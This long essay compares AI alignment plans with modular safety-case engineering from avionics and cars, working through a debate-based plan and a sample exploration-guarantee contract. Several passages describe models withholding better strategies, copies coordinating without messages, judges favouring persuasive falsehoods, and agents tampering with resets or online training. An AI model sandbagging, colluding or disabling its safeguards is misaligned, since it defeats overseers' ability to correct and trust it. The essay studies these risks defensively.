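Dickens says that the whole plan fails if any one of these conditions fails, but this depends on how we count them. Condition 5 contains three alternatives, and the plan could still work if Google fails to align its AI helper, as long as misalignment is easy to spot. Dickens points this out himself and asks for more conditions like it. If we count the alternatives separately, the list has ten conditions, only seven of which can make the plan fail on their own.

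Even seven conditions may be too many. Conditions 6, 7 and 8 are essential only if Google needs AI to solve alignment for it. Shah and colleagues describe automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as their main aim, though they expect to need more of it if AI progress accelerates. Conditions 3 and 4 would matter less if Google put its strictest safeguards on every powerful model without waiting for a test to show that it was dangerous. That would be expensive, but the plan could then work even if the tests were bad.

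On the other hand, the three alternatives in condition 5 are less separate than they look. Dickens's example of an AI helper that might not need to be aligned is one that people monitor using amplified oversight. Google also hopes to use amplified oversight to align its models. A serious flaw in debate could therefore remove two of the alternatives, leaving only the hope that misalignment is easy to spot.

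Dickens wants "breadth-first" plans, whose parts work under different conditions. Suppose action X works if A is true, Y works if B is true even when A is false, and Z works if C is true even when A and B are false. A developer who does all three succeeds if any condition holds. Dickens thinks writing plans this way would show which routes to safety assume the least and make the largest gaps easier to find. He would like companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and governments to require different plans for different speeds of AI progress.

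A commenter under his post gives an example that would take few resources: writing and publishing many stories in which AI systems behave well, so that future models learn from them. The commenter doesn't expect a large effect, but the idea doesn't interfere with anything else. It works only if what models read about AI affects how they behave, a condition unrelated to judges or monitors. Shah and colleagues cite some evidence for this, an experiment in which training a model on documents about cheating for reward made it more likely to cheat.

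The case for breadth seems right to me, but a plan isn't broad just because it has several parts. Google DeepMind's two lines of defence, for example, may both need amplified oversight to work. The list of conditions may also be out of date, because Dickens drafted the article soon after April 2025, finished it about a year later, and says he isn't sure what the companies' current plans are.

### Two kinds of assumption

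Conditions 7 and 8 would need quite different evidence, though they look similar. Condition 7 is about whether an AI could solve the alignment problem without having the abilities that would make it dangerous. Condition 8 is about how hard the problem is.

A LessWrong post on AI-assisted alignment draws this distinction more generally, between assumptions about the shape of the alignment problem and assumptions about which abilities a system can have without also having others.

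Some plans rely only on assumptions about what the alignment problem is like. In one such plan, developers write a set of principles, have an AI grade a model's answers against them, and train the model on the grades. This is enough only if training pushes the model towards values that are good for people, and does so before the model becomes dangerous. The plan doesn't require anyone to build a system that is brilliant at one thing and harmless at everything else.

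Scalable oversight seems to require a model with narrow abilities if the goal is an AI that does alignment research. The post uses chess to explain why. A program trained only on chess could play as well as a general-purpose language model while being able to do almost nothing else. Similarly, a general model that has useful ideas about alignment probably has many other abilities that the research doesn't require, some of them dangerous. Yet the usual proposals start by training a broadly capable model, and nobody knows how to train a narrow one for alignment research, or how narrow it could be.

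The two kinds of assumption also affect each other. If alignment is mostly engineering, with clear tests of success, a fairly narrow system might be able to do it. If it involves open philosophical questions, such as what human values are, the system will probably need much broader abilities.

Distinguishing the two kinds of assumption helps us notice the second kind, which is easy to miss, though one commenter fairly objected that the line between them is blurry. Whether a model becomes friendly before it becomes dangerous, for instance, depends partly on how difficult it is to be dangerous. STEM AI relies on an assumption of the second kind, that a model can be excellent at science while knowing little about people. So does Google DeepMind's idea of a judge that is good enough to recognise sabotage but too weak to collude. The company would have to check this assumption again with each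 new generation, because a more capable model may need a more capable judge.

### Soares's objection

In July 2022, Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that most alignment plans leave the hardest part to someone else. He thinks the hardest part is what he calls the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities at some point start to work far outside the situations it trained on, but its good behaviour doesn't carry over. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have descendants, but they invented birth control once they became capable enough.

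Some researchers hoped to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replies that a method for keeping an AI truthful through the sharp left turn would already be a method for keeping it pointed at a chosen goal, which is the problem he wants solved.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training a second system to report what the main model knows. Soares argues that if the main model suddenly develops new concepts, the reporting system may no longer understand it. If the reporting system does keep up, he argues, it has probably become very capable too, and researchers then have to make sure that it stays honest.

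He is more favorable to interpretability, but expects it to be "a force-multiplier that awaits some other plan". This is a problem for the eleven proposals from 2020, because most of them needed progress in interpretability before they could work. Interpretability and the proposals could still each supply what the other lacks, but someone would have to show that they work together.

He counted roughly three approaches, all supported by MIRI, that were attacking part of the hard problem, and nine or more that either assumed it away or hoped to avoid it. He acknowledges that he may have misunderstood some of the plans. He wrote most of the post as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and showed only a few of these to the researchers themselves.

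Several of those people replied in the comments:

- The main author of the alignment appendix to the truthfulness paper agreed that truthfulness wasn't a plan for solving the central problems. The appendix had said that researchers would meet many of the same difficulties in making an AI truthful as in aligning it.
- A researcher working on ELK said that it was meant as one ingredient in a solution to outer alignment, whereas the sharp left turn was mostly a problem of inner alignment.
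- Paul Christiano, who also worked on ELK, found the objection too vague to use. He prefers to find the hardest difficulty that he can describe concretely, work on that, and give up on an approach only when he can see where it gets stuck.
- Richard Ngo gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right, and objected mainly to his confidence.
- Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind plan, agreed that the plans he favoured didn't deal much with a sharp left turn. He thought it was unlikely, and was trying to solve alignment in the worlds he did expect.

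The first two replies largely concede that these plans borrow guarantees, though their authors had already said so. The others concern whether Soares identified the right missing guarantee, which depends on how likely a sharp left turn is. The comments didn't settle that question. Three years later, the Google DeepMind plan stated its continuity assumption openly and discussed what supports it, which doesn't answer Soares but gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

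### The problems that recur

Soares had also described the work of John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, who replied that he generally tries to work on problems that hold back many strategies. The table below is a rough attempt to identify such problems. "Yes" means the proposal needs a solution, and "helps" means a solution would strengthen it.

Some of the entries are my own inferences. I marked collusion as a problem for amplification because, in Hubinger's versions, a person inspects a model with help from a version of the same model, and that helper might hide the model's problems. I marked exploration as a problem for recursive reward modelling because the model learns only from what it tries.

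The totals show how many proposals share each problem, not how hard the problem is. Weak-to-strong generalisation has only one "yes", but that problem makes up nearly the whole proposal. According to Shah and colleagues, nobody has a good theory of how to guarantee that a model will generalise from weak supervision as its developers want.

| Proposal | Judging work people can't check | Trustworthy interpretability | Exploration guarantee | Good behaviour in rare or new situations | No collusion between AI systems | Useful abilities without dangerous ones |
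|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Recursive reward modelling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Microscope AI | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| STEM AI | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Google DeepMind: training | Yes | Helps | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
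| Google DeepMind: control | Yes | Helps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Proposals that need it** | **5** | **5** | **4** | **6** | **5** | **3** |

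## Stating the conditions under which one argument may use another

Four of the proposals in the table depend on an exploration guarantee. Suppose a research team produced one for a model that was learning to write code. To rely on it, a company training a different model by debate would have to find out what the guarantee covers, compare that with what its own argument requires, and record the result so that somebody notices when it stops being true. Avionics engineers developed a procedure for this in the early 2000s in response to a problem with aircraft computers.

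### Several functions on one computer

Aircraft designers used to give each function its own computer. In integrated modular avionics, many functions share a set of computers, and engineers can add a function or move one to another processor. This makes aircraft cheaper to develop and easier to upgrade. But it complicates the safety case, because engineers traditionally argue that one complete system is safe in one fixed arrangement.

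Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, rejected two obvious solutions to this problem. The first is to argue that every possible arrangement is safe, but the number of arrangements quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten functions that can each run on any of four processors can be arranged in more than a million ways. The second is to argue that a single arrangement is safe and write a new safety case after every change, but this would lose the flexibility that made shared computers attractive.

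Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed dividing a safety case into modules, each with its own claims, evidence and context, which other modules can refer to. Suppose that applications A and B share a computer. One module contains the argument that A is safe, another contains the argument that B is safe, and a third contains the argument that the two can't interfere with each other, for example by overwriting each other's memory. If engineers rewrite A without changing how it interacts with B, they only have to redo the module about A.

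Parts that are each safe can still make an unsafe whole. Kelly expected engineers to write separate modules about how the parts interact, and warned that a change to something all the parts share, such as memory management, could affect every module.

### What a module must declare

Other people can't use a module safely unless they know what it offers and what it depends on. Kelly's modules therefore have an interface that lists seven things:

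1. The claims that the module supports.
2. The evidence it presents.
3. The context it defines.
4. The claims it needs some other module to support.
5. The claims it relies on in particular named modules.
6. The evidence it relies on in named modules.
7. The context it relies on in named modules.

The debate plan's exploration guarantee is currently a claim that needs support from another module, as yet unknown. If a team published a suitable argument, the debate plan could name that argument as the module it relies on.

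Programmers usually hide a component's inner workings behind its interface. Kelly hides less of an argument, because a condition deep inside it can limit what it shows. His example of what can go wrong is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up within a minute of its first launch in 1996. It reused guidance software that had worked well for years on Ariane 4. The software worked only if the rocket's sideways speed fit a certain number format, and nobody checked that condition against Ariane 5, whose sideways speed was too large.

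The current version of the GSN standard, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group published in 2021, rearranges the interface into six items. Authors must now list the context for each claim separately, including context the claim inherits from further up the argument.

### Away goals

A claim in GSN is a "goal", so Kelly called a claim supported in another module an "away goal". It looks like an ordinary claim box with that module's name at the bottom.

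For example, an engineer might argue that a system is safe because functions A, B and C are each safe. This argument holds only if the functions are independent, which may take a long argument to show. The engineer can add an away goal, "All functions are independent", which points to the module containing that argument. The engineer may not add support beneath the away goal, because that support belongs in the other module.

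Under the current standard, an away goal must repeat the original claim word for word. Anyone who draws one also asserts that the claim's original context is consistent with its new context, which is easy to forget when copying a claim.

### Joining two modules

To join two modules, Kelly's engineers first check that a claim one module needs matches a claim the other supports. They then check that the evidence and context in the two modules are consistent, and that anything one module cites in the other exists. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group added a check that the supporting claim is strong enough for the argument that relies on it.

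The existence check sounds trivial, but the debate sketch would fail it, because box E5.3 cites exploration guarantees that don't exist yet.

If the join succeeds, the engineers record it in a safety case contract. The contract states which claim in one module supports which need in another, and on what conditions. Kelly's version is a table that lists the modules, the matched claims, the evidence and context the engineers found consistent, and the cross-references they resolved. As long as the contract's terms remain true, a team can change the contents of its module without other teams having to re-examine theirs.

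Checking that the modules' assumptions are consistent is the hard part. Suppose one module shows that a processor won't overheat, assuming a temperature between 10 and 20°C, and another shows that a sensor is accurate, assuming a temperature between 20 and 30°C. Even if both arguments are good and their claims are exactly what the system needs, together they support a safe system only at 20°C.

The GSN standard gives an even simpler example. One module requires a property to hold seven days a week, and another provides good evidence that it holds from Monday to Friday. Although the claims match, the second module can't support the first because its evidence doesn't cover the weekend.

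Evidence can also conflict. A team may have tested its software on a processor that runs at a different speed from the one in the aircraft. A calculation in one module may treat two parts as independent, while a system diagram in another module shows that they aren't. Kelly admits that this check is easy to state but hard to carry out, partly because different teams describe the same system with different kinds of model.

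To make claims easier to join, he advises authors not to narrow the context unnecessarily. A mains adaptor approved for 110 to 250 volts, for example, is useful in more countries than one approved only for 110 to 120. He also advises them to require only the minimum they can accept, since another module can always exceed it, and to specify the outcome they need but not how to achieve it. The debate plan should therefore require evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward, and leave open whether that evidence comes from interpretability, learning theory or something else.

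### What changed when engineers tried it

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies, used Kelly's method to build a modular safety case for an aircraft system, with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence in 2006. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, report that the contract tables were difficult to use. It wasn't clear what belonged in them. The tables had no space for explaining why one claim supported another when the two weren't identical, and the main diagrams didn't show which modules a contract had linked.

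In the main example, the module about applications needs a claim that the computer prevents unwanted communication between applications. The module about the computer instead offers a claim about partitioning, or keeping applications in separate compartments, so somebody has to explain how partitioning prevents that communication. A note further down in the computer module also limits its argument to two partitions, p and q. Although the claim at the top looks general, the argument doesn't cover applications in any other partition.

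The group made several changes, working with Kelly:

- A contract became a small GSN argument with its own symbol, so that authors could explain why the match works. The module that needs support now refers to the contract, and engineers can change the supplier without editing that module.
- The contract has to collect context from above the matched claims, and also any restrictions from below, such as the limit to p and q.
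- Each module has an owner, who alone decides which of its claims other modules may use. Making more claims public helps people reuse the module, but it also makes the effects of a change harder to trace.
- Contexts no longer have to match. It must be possible for them all to be true at once, and the supporting claim must do its job everywhere that the supported claim applies. A part that works from 0 to 40°C can support a claim about 10 to 20°C.

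Fenn and colleagues were still testing the new contracts when they wrote, and said more work was needed on judging whether contexts are compatible. The GSN standard has since adopted their contract modules, while keeping tables for simple cases. But the working group still describes knowing which context to record as "extremely difficult for complex systems", and recommends checklists and careful thought.

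### Using parts that somebody else has approved

Regulated industries face the same question when a manufacturer buys a part that already has its own safety evidence. *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, 2016) cites estimates that verification documents cost more than $100 per line of code, and up to $1,000 for highly critical applications. Companies therefore want to reuse these documents, but safety is a property of the whole system, so evidence about a part doesn't automatically carry over to a new system.

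ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, allows a supplier to develop a part, such as a microcontroller, without knowing which vehicle it will go into. Such a part is called a "safety element out of context". The supplier must write down its assumptions about what the vehicle will demand of the part and what conditions the vehicle will provide. The company that builds the part into a vehicle system must check these assumptions during integration. If one is false, the part or the system around it has to change.

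Šljivo and colleagues describe a software component that estimates a value, such as fuel level, from an unreliable sensor. The component guarantees an estimate within 2% of the true value, provided that the sensor's error stays within 10%, that the sensor never gives three bad readings in a row, and that the inputs stay within certain ranges. A manufacturer whose sensor sometimes gives five bad readings in a row can't use that guarantee, even if the simulations supporting it were good. Under their method, a company may reuse evidence only if the new system meets every assumption recorded with it.

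The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular AC 20-148 covers reusable software components, such as operating systems. The regulator can accept a component's evidence when it approves the first product that uses the component. The developer then has to tell later users about the component's limitations and the work left for them to do. For each later product, the company seeking approval must show during that project that the component is suitable and that the company has met the conditions for using it.

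The other scheme, DO-297, is guidance for integrated modular avionics, the shared computers that prompted Kelly's work. It lets a regulator accept a system in stages: the computing modules, the applications, the combined system and finally its installation in an aircraft. Acceptance at an early stage counts towards final approval but doesn't permit anyone to fly the part. The system integrator checks the suppliers' assumptions against one another when it combines their work. The company seeking approval for the aircraft checks the remaining assumptions at installation.

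Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating computer security, has a similar procedure called composite evaluation. It is common for smart cards, where one company may write a payment application for another company's certified chip. The chip's evaluators prepare a report for the laboratory that evaluates the finished card, and the chip's maker provides instructions for using it securely. That laboratory checks that the application's developer followed the instructions and that the two sets of security claims are consistent. The smart-card rules also limit how old the chip report may be, because attackers keep finding new methods.

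In each of these schemes, the supplier must disclose its assumptions, but the decisive check happens later, once someone knows where the part will be used. For the debate plan, the AI company that trains the agent would have to do this check. The researchers who produced the exploration guarantee couldn't do it in advance, because they wouldn't know how the company would train its model.

### Building modules from formal contracts

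Kelly compared his interfaces to an existing way of specifying software, now usually called assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one shows that a component has a property if its surroundings meet stated assumptions. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) build safety cases directly from contracts that state these assumptions and guarantees.

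Each contract consists of a guarantee and the assumptions it depends on. Each component has a module containing the argument that its guarantee holds if its assumptions do. Separate modules cover the links between components, with arguments that one component's guarantee is enough to make another's assumption true. If a company replaces a supplier, it needs a new module for the new component and has to check the link again. The module for the component that uses the supplier's guarantee can stay the same because its argument relies on the assumption without referring to the supplier.

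The formal theory helps show that the contracts fit together, but it can't show that they cover everything important. People who understand the components have to judge that.

McGeorge and Glomsrud later applied the approach to a self-navigating ferry in *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025). They had first tried to write a single safety argument for the ferry, but it needed too many claims with too many connections, and the companies involved didn't necessarily want to show one another all their details. AI companies that are secretive about their training methods could well have the same problem.

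Each part of the argument can be tested separately. A contract is flawed if its guarantee could fail even when all its assumptions are true. A link is flawed if the supplier's guarantee could be true while the user's assumption is false.

The ferry example shows why the wording of an assumption matters. The outline contract for the ferry's route planner includes the assumption that the planner receives all the estimated data about obstacles. If the detection system misses a kayak, it makes no estimate of the kayak's position. The assumption is still true, because the planner has received every estimate there is, but the ferry may hit the kayak. Somebody needs to strengthen the assumption to cover every obstacle within a certain distance, and then find out whether the detection system can guarantee that.

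### Contracts for AI agents

In 2026, several research groups wrote assume-guarantee contracts for AI agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the simple example of an agent that handles refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid information about what the agent may refund, and guarantees that the agent stays within that limit. Software follows the agent's actions and distinguishes a broken guarantee from a failed assumption. If the agent refunds too much because the policy service gave it the wrong limit, the assumption failed.

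*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) chains several contracts together. In its example, a caregiver sends a robot to visit three rooms. The first layer guarantees that the plan is authorised and follows the rules. The second layer assumes this and guarantees that the robot acts only in approved conditions, so this layer blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The final layer relies on that guarantee while it controls the robot's movements. The architecture is a proposal, and Bensalem and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to keep such contracts valid as conditions drift from those in which engineers tested them.

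*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to supply a proof, which a program checks, before each action. It also shows when developers can combine proofs about separate modules, such as one for payments and one for hotel bookings. Running either module must not change the other in a way that the other's proof doesn't allow for.

Even then, people have to agree on what the records mean. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a booking record might mean the hotel issued a confirmation, or that it is still holding the room. If the hotel cancels, the unchanged record is still true in the first sense but false in the second.

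They also suggest three ways to deal with a condition that nobody has proved. Someone can take responsibility for it, the parties can make failure less likely, or they can openly accept the risk. The parties then record their choice next to the condition. This would be a good habit for AI safety cases, which often cite "future research" instead of naming who is responsible.

Contracts like these work best for actions that software can observe, such as an agent issuing too large a refund. Software can't detect an argument that a model deliberately didn't try, so a contract for an exploration guarantee has to rely much more on evidence collected beforehand.

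### A sample contract for an exploration guarantee

According to Buhl and colleagues, one advantage of asking for an exploration guarantee is that researchers don't have to define scheming, the pursuit of a goal that an AI system hides from its developers. Researchers only have to show that the model isn't giving up substantial reward, so the contract can include a number.

The contract below is an illustration. All the numbers are invented, and nobody can currently supply the evidence.

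| Entry | Terms |
|---|---|
| Modules | The debate case needs support; the exploration case provides it |
| Claim needed | Neither debater could raise its average score by more than 3 points out of 100 by changing its strategy |
| Claim offered | Neither debater is holding back a strategy within its abilities that would raise its average score by more than 2 points |
| Not covered | Better strategies that training is too weak to find |
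| Model | The final version from one named training run |
| Training range | One version of the debate rules and one judge model; conceptual and empirical questions about AI research; a stated limit on length and computing power |
| Evidence | Further training against a frozen debater; a search for better arguments using a trusted model; an examination of the model's internals that explains why its scores levelled off |
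| Who checks | The AI company's safety team, with an outside reviewer, before first use and after every retraining |
| Expiry | At the next retraining or after 90 days, whichever comes first |
| Void if | The company changes the judge, the rules or the type of question; anyone trains the model to pass these tests; the model learns how the tests work; anyone finds a withheld strategy worth more than 2 points |

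The exploration guarantee only partly matches the debate case's assumption. The debate case assumes that no much better strategy exists, while the exploration case rules out only those the model is holding back, so the guarantee could be true and the assumption false. To close the gap, someone would have to show that the strategies training can't find are also worth no more than 3 points. The debate sketch has no evidence for this, so the company would have to find someone to investigate it or record that it accepts the risk.

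**The training range matters as much as the claim.** Suppose the exploration team tested the model on mathematics problems, where a computer could check the answers, and found no sign that it was holding back. The debate case could not conclude from this that "the model does not hold back in debate training", because a model might explore honestly when it can tell that its answers are checkable and hold back on open research questions, where they aren't. The evidence would be sound for mathematics, but the join would fail because, as in the weekday example, the evidence would cover only part of the range the debate case needs.

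**The evidence also rests on assumptions.** A small fall in the frozen debater's score is reassuring only if the opponent argued as well as it could, and in the debate plan the opponent may be a copy of the same model. Searching with a trusted model avoids this problem. Developers could have that model generate many arguments and keep the best, then measure how much a more thorough search improves the score. But the trusted model may be less capable, so it could miss strategies available to the main model. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that researchers will need new techniques for looking inside models, which is why the contract requires some evidence of that kind.

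**The expiry date could make the plan impractical.** Each round of the debate plan's online training produces a slightly different model. If the company retrains every week and the exploration tests take a month, the contract will almost never be in force. The company could retrain less often, but errors would then have longer to build up. The exploration team could instead try to show that its guarantee survives small amounts of retraining, but this new claim would need its own evidence. The 90-day limit, like the age limit on smart-card reports, allows for new discoveries, since somebody may find a better way to detect withheld strategies or to hide them.

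**Some of the conditions that void the contract are hard to observe.** The company will know if it changes the judge, but it may not know if the model has learned how the tests work, perhaps from a research paper in its training data. The company could keep some tests secret and look for signs that the model recognises the others. It also has to decide in advance what to do with any agent still running when the contract becomes void.

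## Planning for the failure of a guarantee, and checking for circular support

A contract between two arguments can be wrong even when it is in force. If the exploration guarantee turned out to be false, the debate plan would lose more than the one claim that cites it, so someone should work out beforehand what else would fail. Rushby (2001) addressed this problem for aircraft software in *Modular Certification* and concluded that engineers can't, in general, approve an aircraft part by part, but that a narrower version of the idea might work.

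### Failures cross boundaries

Regulators approve an aircraft as a whole, but suppliers would rather reuse a part's safety argument from one aircraft to the next. Reuse is difficult because an interface describes how parts affect one another in normal operation, while much of a safety assessment is about what happens when they fail.

Rushby's example is Concorde's tyres. In normal operation they carry the aircraft's weight along the runway, and they give off heat when the wheels retract after take-off. A tyre maker can test for strength, heat and performance on wet runways. But a tyre that disintegrates can send debris into the fuel tanks in the wing, as happened in a fatal crash in 2000. Tyres and fuel tanks don't normally interact, so nobody would think to list this danger in the interface of either. The same tyre might be harmless on an aircraft with its tanks elsewhere, so the tyre maker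 can't determine alone whether the tyre is safe.

Safety features can also fail in this way. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a near meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra precaution broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

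The debate plan may also have a hidden path. The resets should keep one run from helping the next, but Buhl and colleagues point out that the runs might coordinate without exchanging messages. Because every run uses the same model, each could predict what the others would do and act to match.

### Partitioning, and guarantees for bad days

Several programs can share an aircraft's computers, such as the engine controller and the controller for the thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's jet to slow the aircraft after landing. Rushby asked the narrower question of whether engineers could assess each program using only assumptions about the others, while still assessing it as part of a particular aircraft.

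They would first need partitioning, which means that something outside the programs stops a faulty one from overwriting another's memory, using up its processor time or blocking its messages. A faulty program can then do harm only by sending bad data or doing its own job badly. The enforcement has to come from outside because nobody can rely on a failed program to leave other programs' memory alone.

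The programs also need two kinds of guarantee. A normal guarantee covers what a program delivers when everything works. An abnormal guarantee covers what it still delivers after a failure, and there may be several of these, each weaker than the one before. A failed component may still deliver something because its parts can fail separately. If the engine controller's software crashes, for example, a mechanical backup might still control the engine or shut it down safely.

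The assumptions come in the same two kinds. Normally the reverser uses data from the engine controller, checks that the data are recent and intact, and does something safe if they aren't. After a failure, it may need to assume only that the engine won't go out of control, which the engine's designers have to show anyway. This is a good model for borrowed guarantees in general, because a plan is sturdier if its worst-case assumption is something that somebody else must establish regardless.

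Rushby adds the design principle that no component should let another control its progress. A program that waits for a crashed program to acknowledge a message will wait forever. It should instead send the data and carry on.

### The controlled-failure rule

Even with partitioning, one failure can set off a series of others, which Rushby calls the domino effect. For example, if program A fails and sends poorer data, program B may fall back to a simpler mode that no longer gives A something it needs, so A gets even worse.

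To prevent it, engineers put guarantees and faults on a single scale. Normal guarantees are at level 0, and higher numbers mean weaker guarantees or more severe faults. Under the controlled-failure rule, the level of a component's guarantee must be no higher than the highest level among its own internal faults and the guarantees it receives from the components it interacts with.

The table applies this to the engine and the reverser. The levels are invented, but they draw on a real constraint. Rushby writes in a later paper that any thrust above idle could blow off the reverser's doors if they are unlatched.

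| Level | Engine controller | Reverser controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct thrust, up-to-date engine data | Working doors, up-to-date reports of their position |
| 1 | Correct thrust, but engine data may be missing | Doors latched shut, but reports may be missing |
| 2 | No more than idle thrust | Doors may be unlatched, but a separate switch gives a warning |

Suppose the engine controller loses its data link during take-off, which is a level 1 fault. The reverser detects that the data are old, so it latches its doors and drops to level 1. Its reports may now stop. The engine controller has a level 1 fault and a neighbour at level 1, so the rule requires it to stay at level 1 and keep delivering correct thrust. It can do so safely because a missing report without a warning from the switch means that the doors are latched. The failure spreads no further, though the pilots may have to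 land without the reverser.

Now suppose nobody wrote down what a missing report means. A cautious designer might have the engine controller assume the doors could be open and cut the engine to idle. That puts the engine at level 2 when nothing worse than level 1 has happened, which breaks the rule. The aircraft loses an engine's thrust on take-off because of a broken data link, even though each program did something that looked safe by itself.

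The scale also saves work. Rushby (2007) explains in *Just-in-Time Certification* that ten components with three degraded modes each could fail in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. With the rule, engineers can check each component once per level, for 30 checks in all.

### What the debate plan delivers when a guarantee is false

For each guarantee an AI safety plan borrows, we can ask what the plan would still deliver if that guarantee were false.

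If the exploration guarantee is false and the agent is much less honest than the company believes, that undermines the sketch's fourth claim as well as its first. The fourth claim is that the setting can tolerate some errors, but this depends on the error rate, so the claim isn't an independent fallback. In the earlier example, a run has 2,000 actions and sabotage takes 20 bad ones. An error rate of one in a thousand, or about 2 bad actions per run, is tolerable, but one in a hundred, or about 20, isn't.

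The data centre's isolation would remain, because it doesn't depend on the agent being honest. The plan could therefore offer an abnormal guarantee that even a dishonest agent can affect the outside world only through what it sends back to staff. The company could then decide to use only results that people can reproduce without the agent. This would give up much of the benefit of having the agent, but the company would know what it could still rely on.

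However, the company might never learn when to switch. The reverser can check how old its data are, but the company has no such test for whether a model is holding back. An abnormal mode that starts only after a failure is detected is useless if nobody can detect the failure, so the company has to apply the restriction from the beginning or openly accept the risk.

The table extends this to other guarantees in the debate plan. Most of the entries are inferences from the sketch.

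| If this is false | The plan still delivers | Would the company notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments are stable | No answer where the argument is unstable | Yes |
| The model isn't holding back | Containment, but untrustworthy papers | Probably not |
| The judge model is accurate | Containment, but retraining may make the agent worse | Only by comparing its verdicts with people's |
| Online training works correctly | An agent that was honest when training ended but may drift | Yes, if staff check the training records |
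| Resets erase everything | A limit on bad actions per run, but not across runs | Perhaps not |
| The data centre is isolated | Only the agent's own honesty | Perhaps too late |

A domino effect is most likely if the judge model becomes inaccurate. The company keeps retraining the agent on the judge's verdicts, so if the judge starts to favour persuasive falsehoods, the next version of the agent will produce more of them. If the company also updates the judge using those debates, the judge may get worse too. A controlled failure would require a stopping rule. For example, whenever the judge's verdicts differ too often from people's, staff could halt retraining and restore an earlier version of both models.

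### Does anything outside the model enforce the separation?

An abnormal guarantee is of little use if the agent can undo it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, and that developers may need evidence that it won't tamper with the safeguards, for example by switching off online training. Partitioning would mean that the agent cannot reach the controls. Evidence that the agent is disposed not to tamper with them wouldn't establish this, and that disposition could disappear in the same failure that made the agent dangerous.

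The sketch correctly has the reset happen after a fixed period. If staff instead waited for the agent to report that it had finished, a misbehaving agent could put off its own reset.

But partitioning doesn't make the permitted channels safe. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) gives the example of a computer that holds secret files and may release information only after a program has removed the secrets. Partitioning can ensure that nothing gets around that program, but not that the program removes every secret. Similarly, an isolated data centre can ensure that every paper goes through the checker model, but someone still has to show that the checker catches false papers.

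It is also unclear what could partition one copy of a model from another. In the debate sketch, both debaters are the same system during training, and the checker is a further-trained version of the model. Running them on separate machines stops them from overwriting each other's memory, but it doesn't remove a tendency they all learned. Rushby's method assumes that a component's failure reaches its neighbours only through what it sends them, but copies of one model violate this assumption.

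### When two arguments support each other

A plan can also look complete because two of its arguments support each other. The bad version of this is simple:

1. A is true if B is true.
2. B is true if A is true.
3. Therefore, A and B are both true.

The first two statements would also be true if A and B were both false. Two job applicants who list each other as references have this kind of support.

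Engineers can't simply ban circular dependence, because real systems contain it. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) describes a network of computers that have to agree on the time and on which computers are currently working. They need to know which computers are working to agree on the time, and they need synchronised clocks to know which computers are working. But the network operates in rounds, and each step depends only on results from earlier rounds. Agreement on the time in round 10 depends on the list of working computers from round 9, which depends on the clocks in round 8, and so on back to the start.

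The sound form of the argument uses this ordering:

1. A and B are both true at the start.
2. If B has been true up to now, A will be true at the next step.
3. If A has been true up to now, B will be true at the next step.
4. Therefore, A and B are always true.

This works because there can't be a first step at which A or B fails. Both would have been true at every earlier step, so statements 2 and 3 would guarantee that both are true at that step too.

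*Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) gave an early method of this type for programs that communicate by sending messages. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) showed more generally when such reasoning is valid. The important distinction is between what computer scientists call safety properties (claims that something bad never happens) and liveness properties (claims that something good eventually happens).

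Their example has two devices, each wired to the other. The first sends a 1 if it receives a 2, the second sends a 2 if it receives a 1, and otherwise they do nothing. So the first device will never send a 1 if it never receives a 2, and the second will never send a 2 if it never receives a 1. It follows that neither number is ever sent. The same reasoning fails when "never" is replaced with "eventually". It's true that the first device will eventually send a 1 if it eventually receives a 2, and that the second will eventually send a 2 if it eventually receives a 1. But it doesn't follow that the numbers are eventually sent, because each device waits for the other forever.

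The proof relies on there being a first moment of failure, as there is when a "never" is broken. It breaks down for "eventually" because, however long the devices have waited, one of them might still send something tomorrow. Abadi and Lamport showed that the circular rule is valid, under some technical conditions, as long as the components' assumptions about their surroundings are all of the "never" kind, even if their guarantees include "eventually". They later simplified the conditions in *Conjoining Specifications* by requiring each component's guarantee to last at least one step longer than its assumption.

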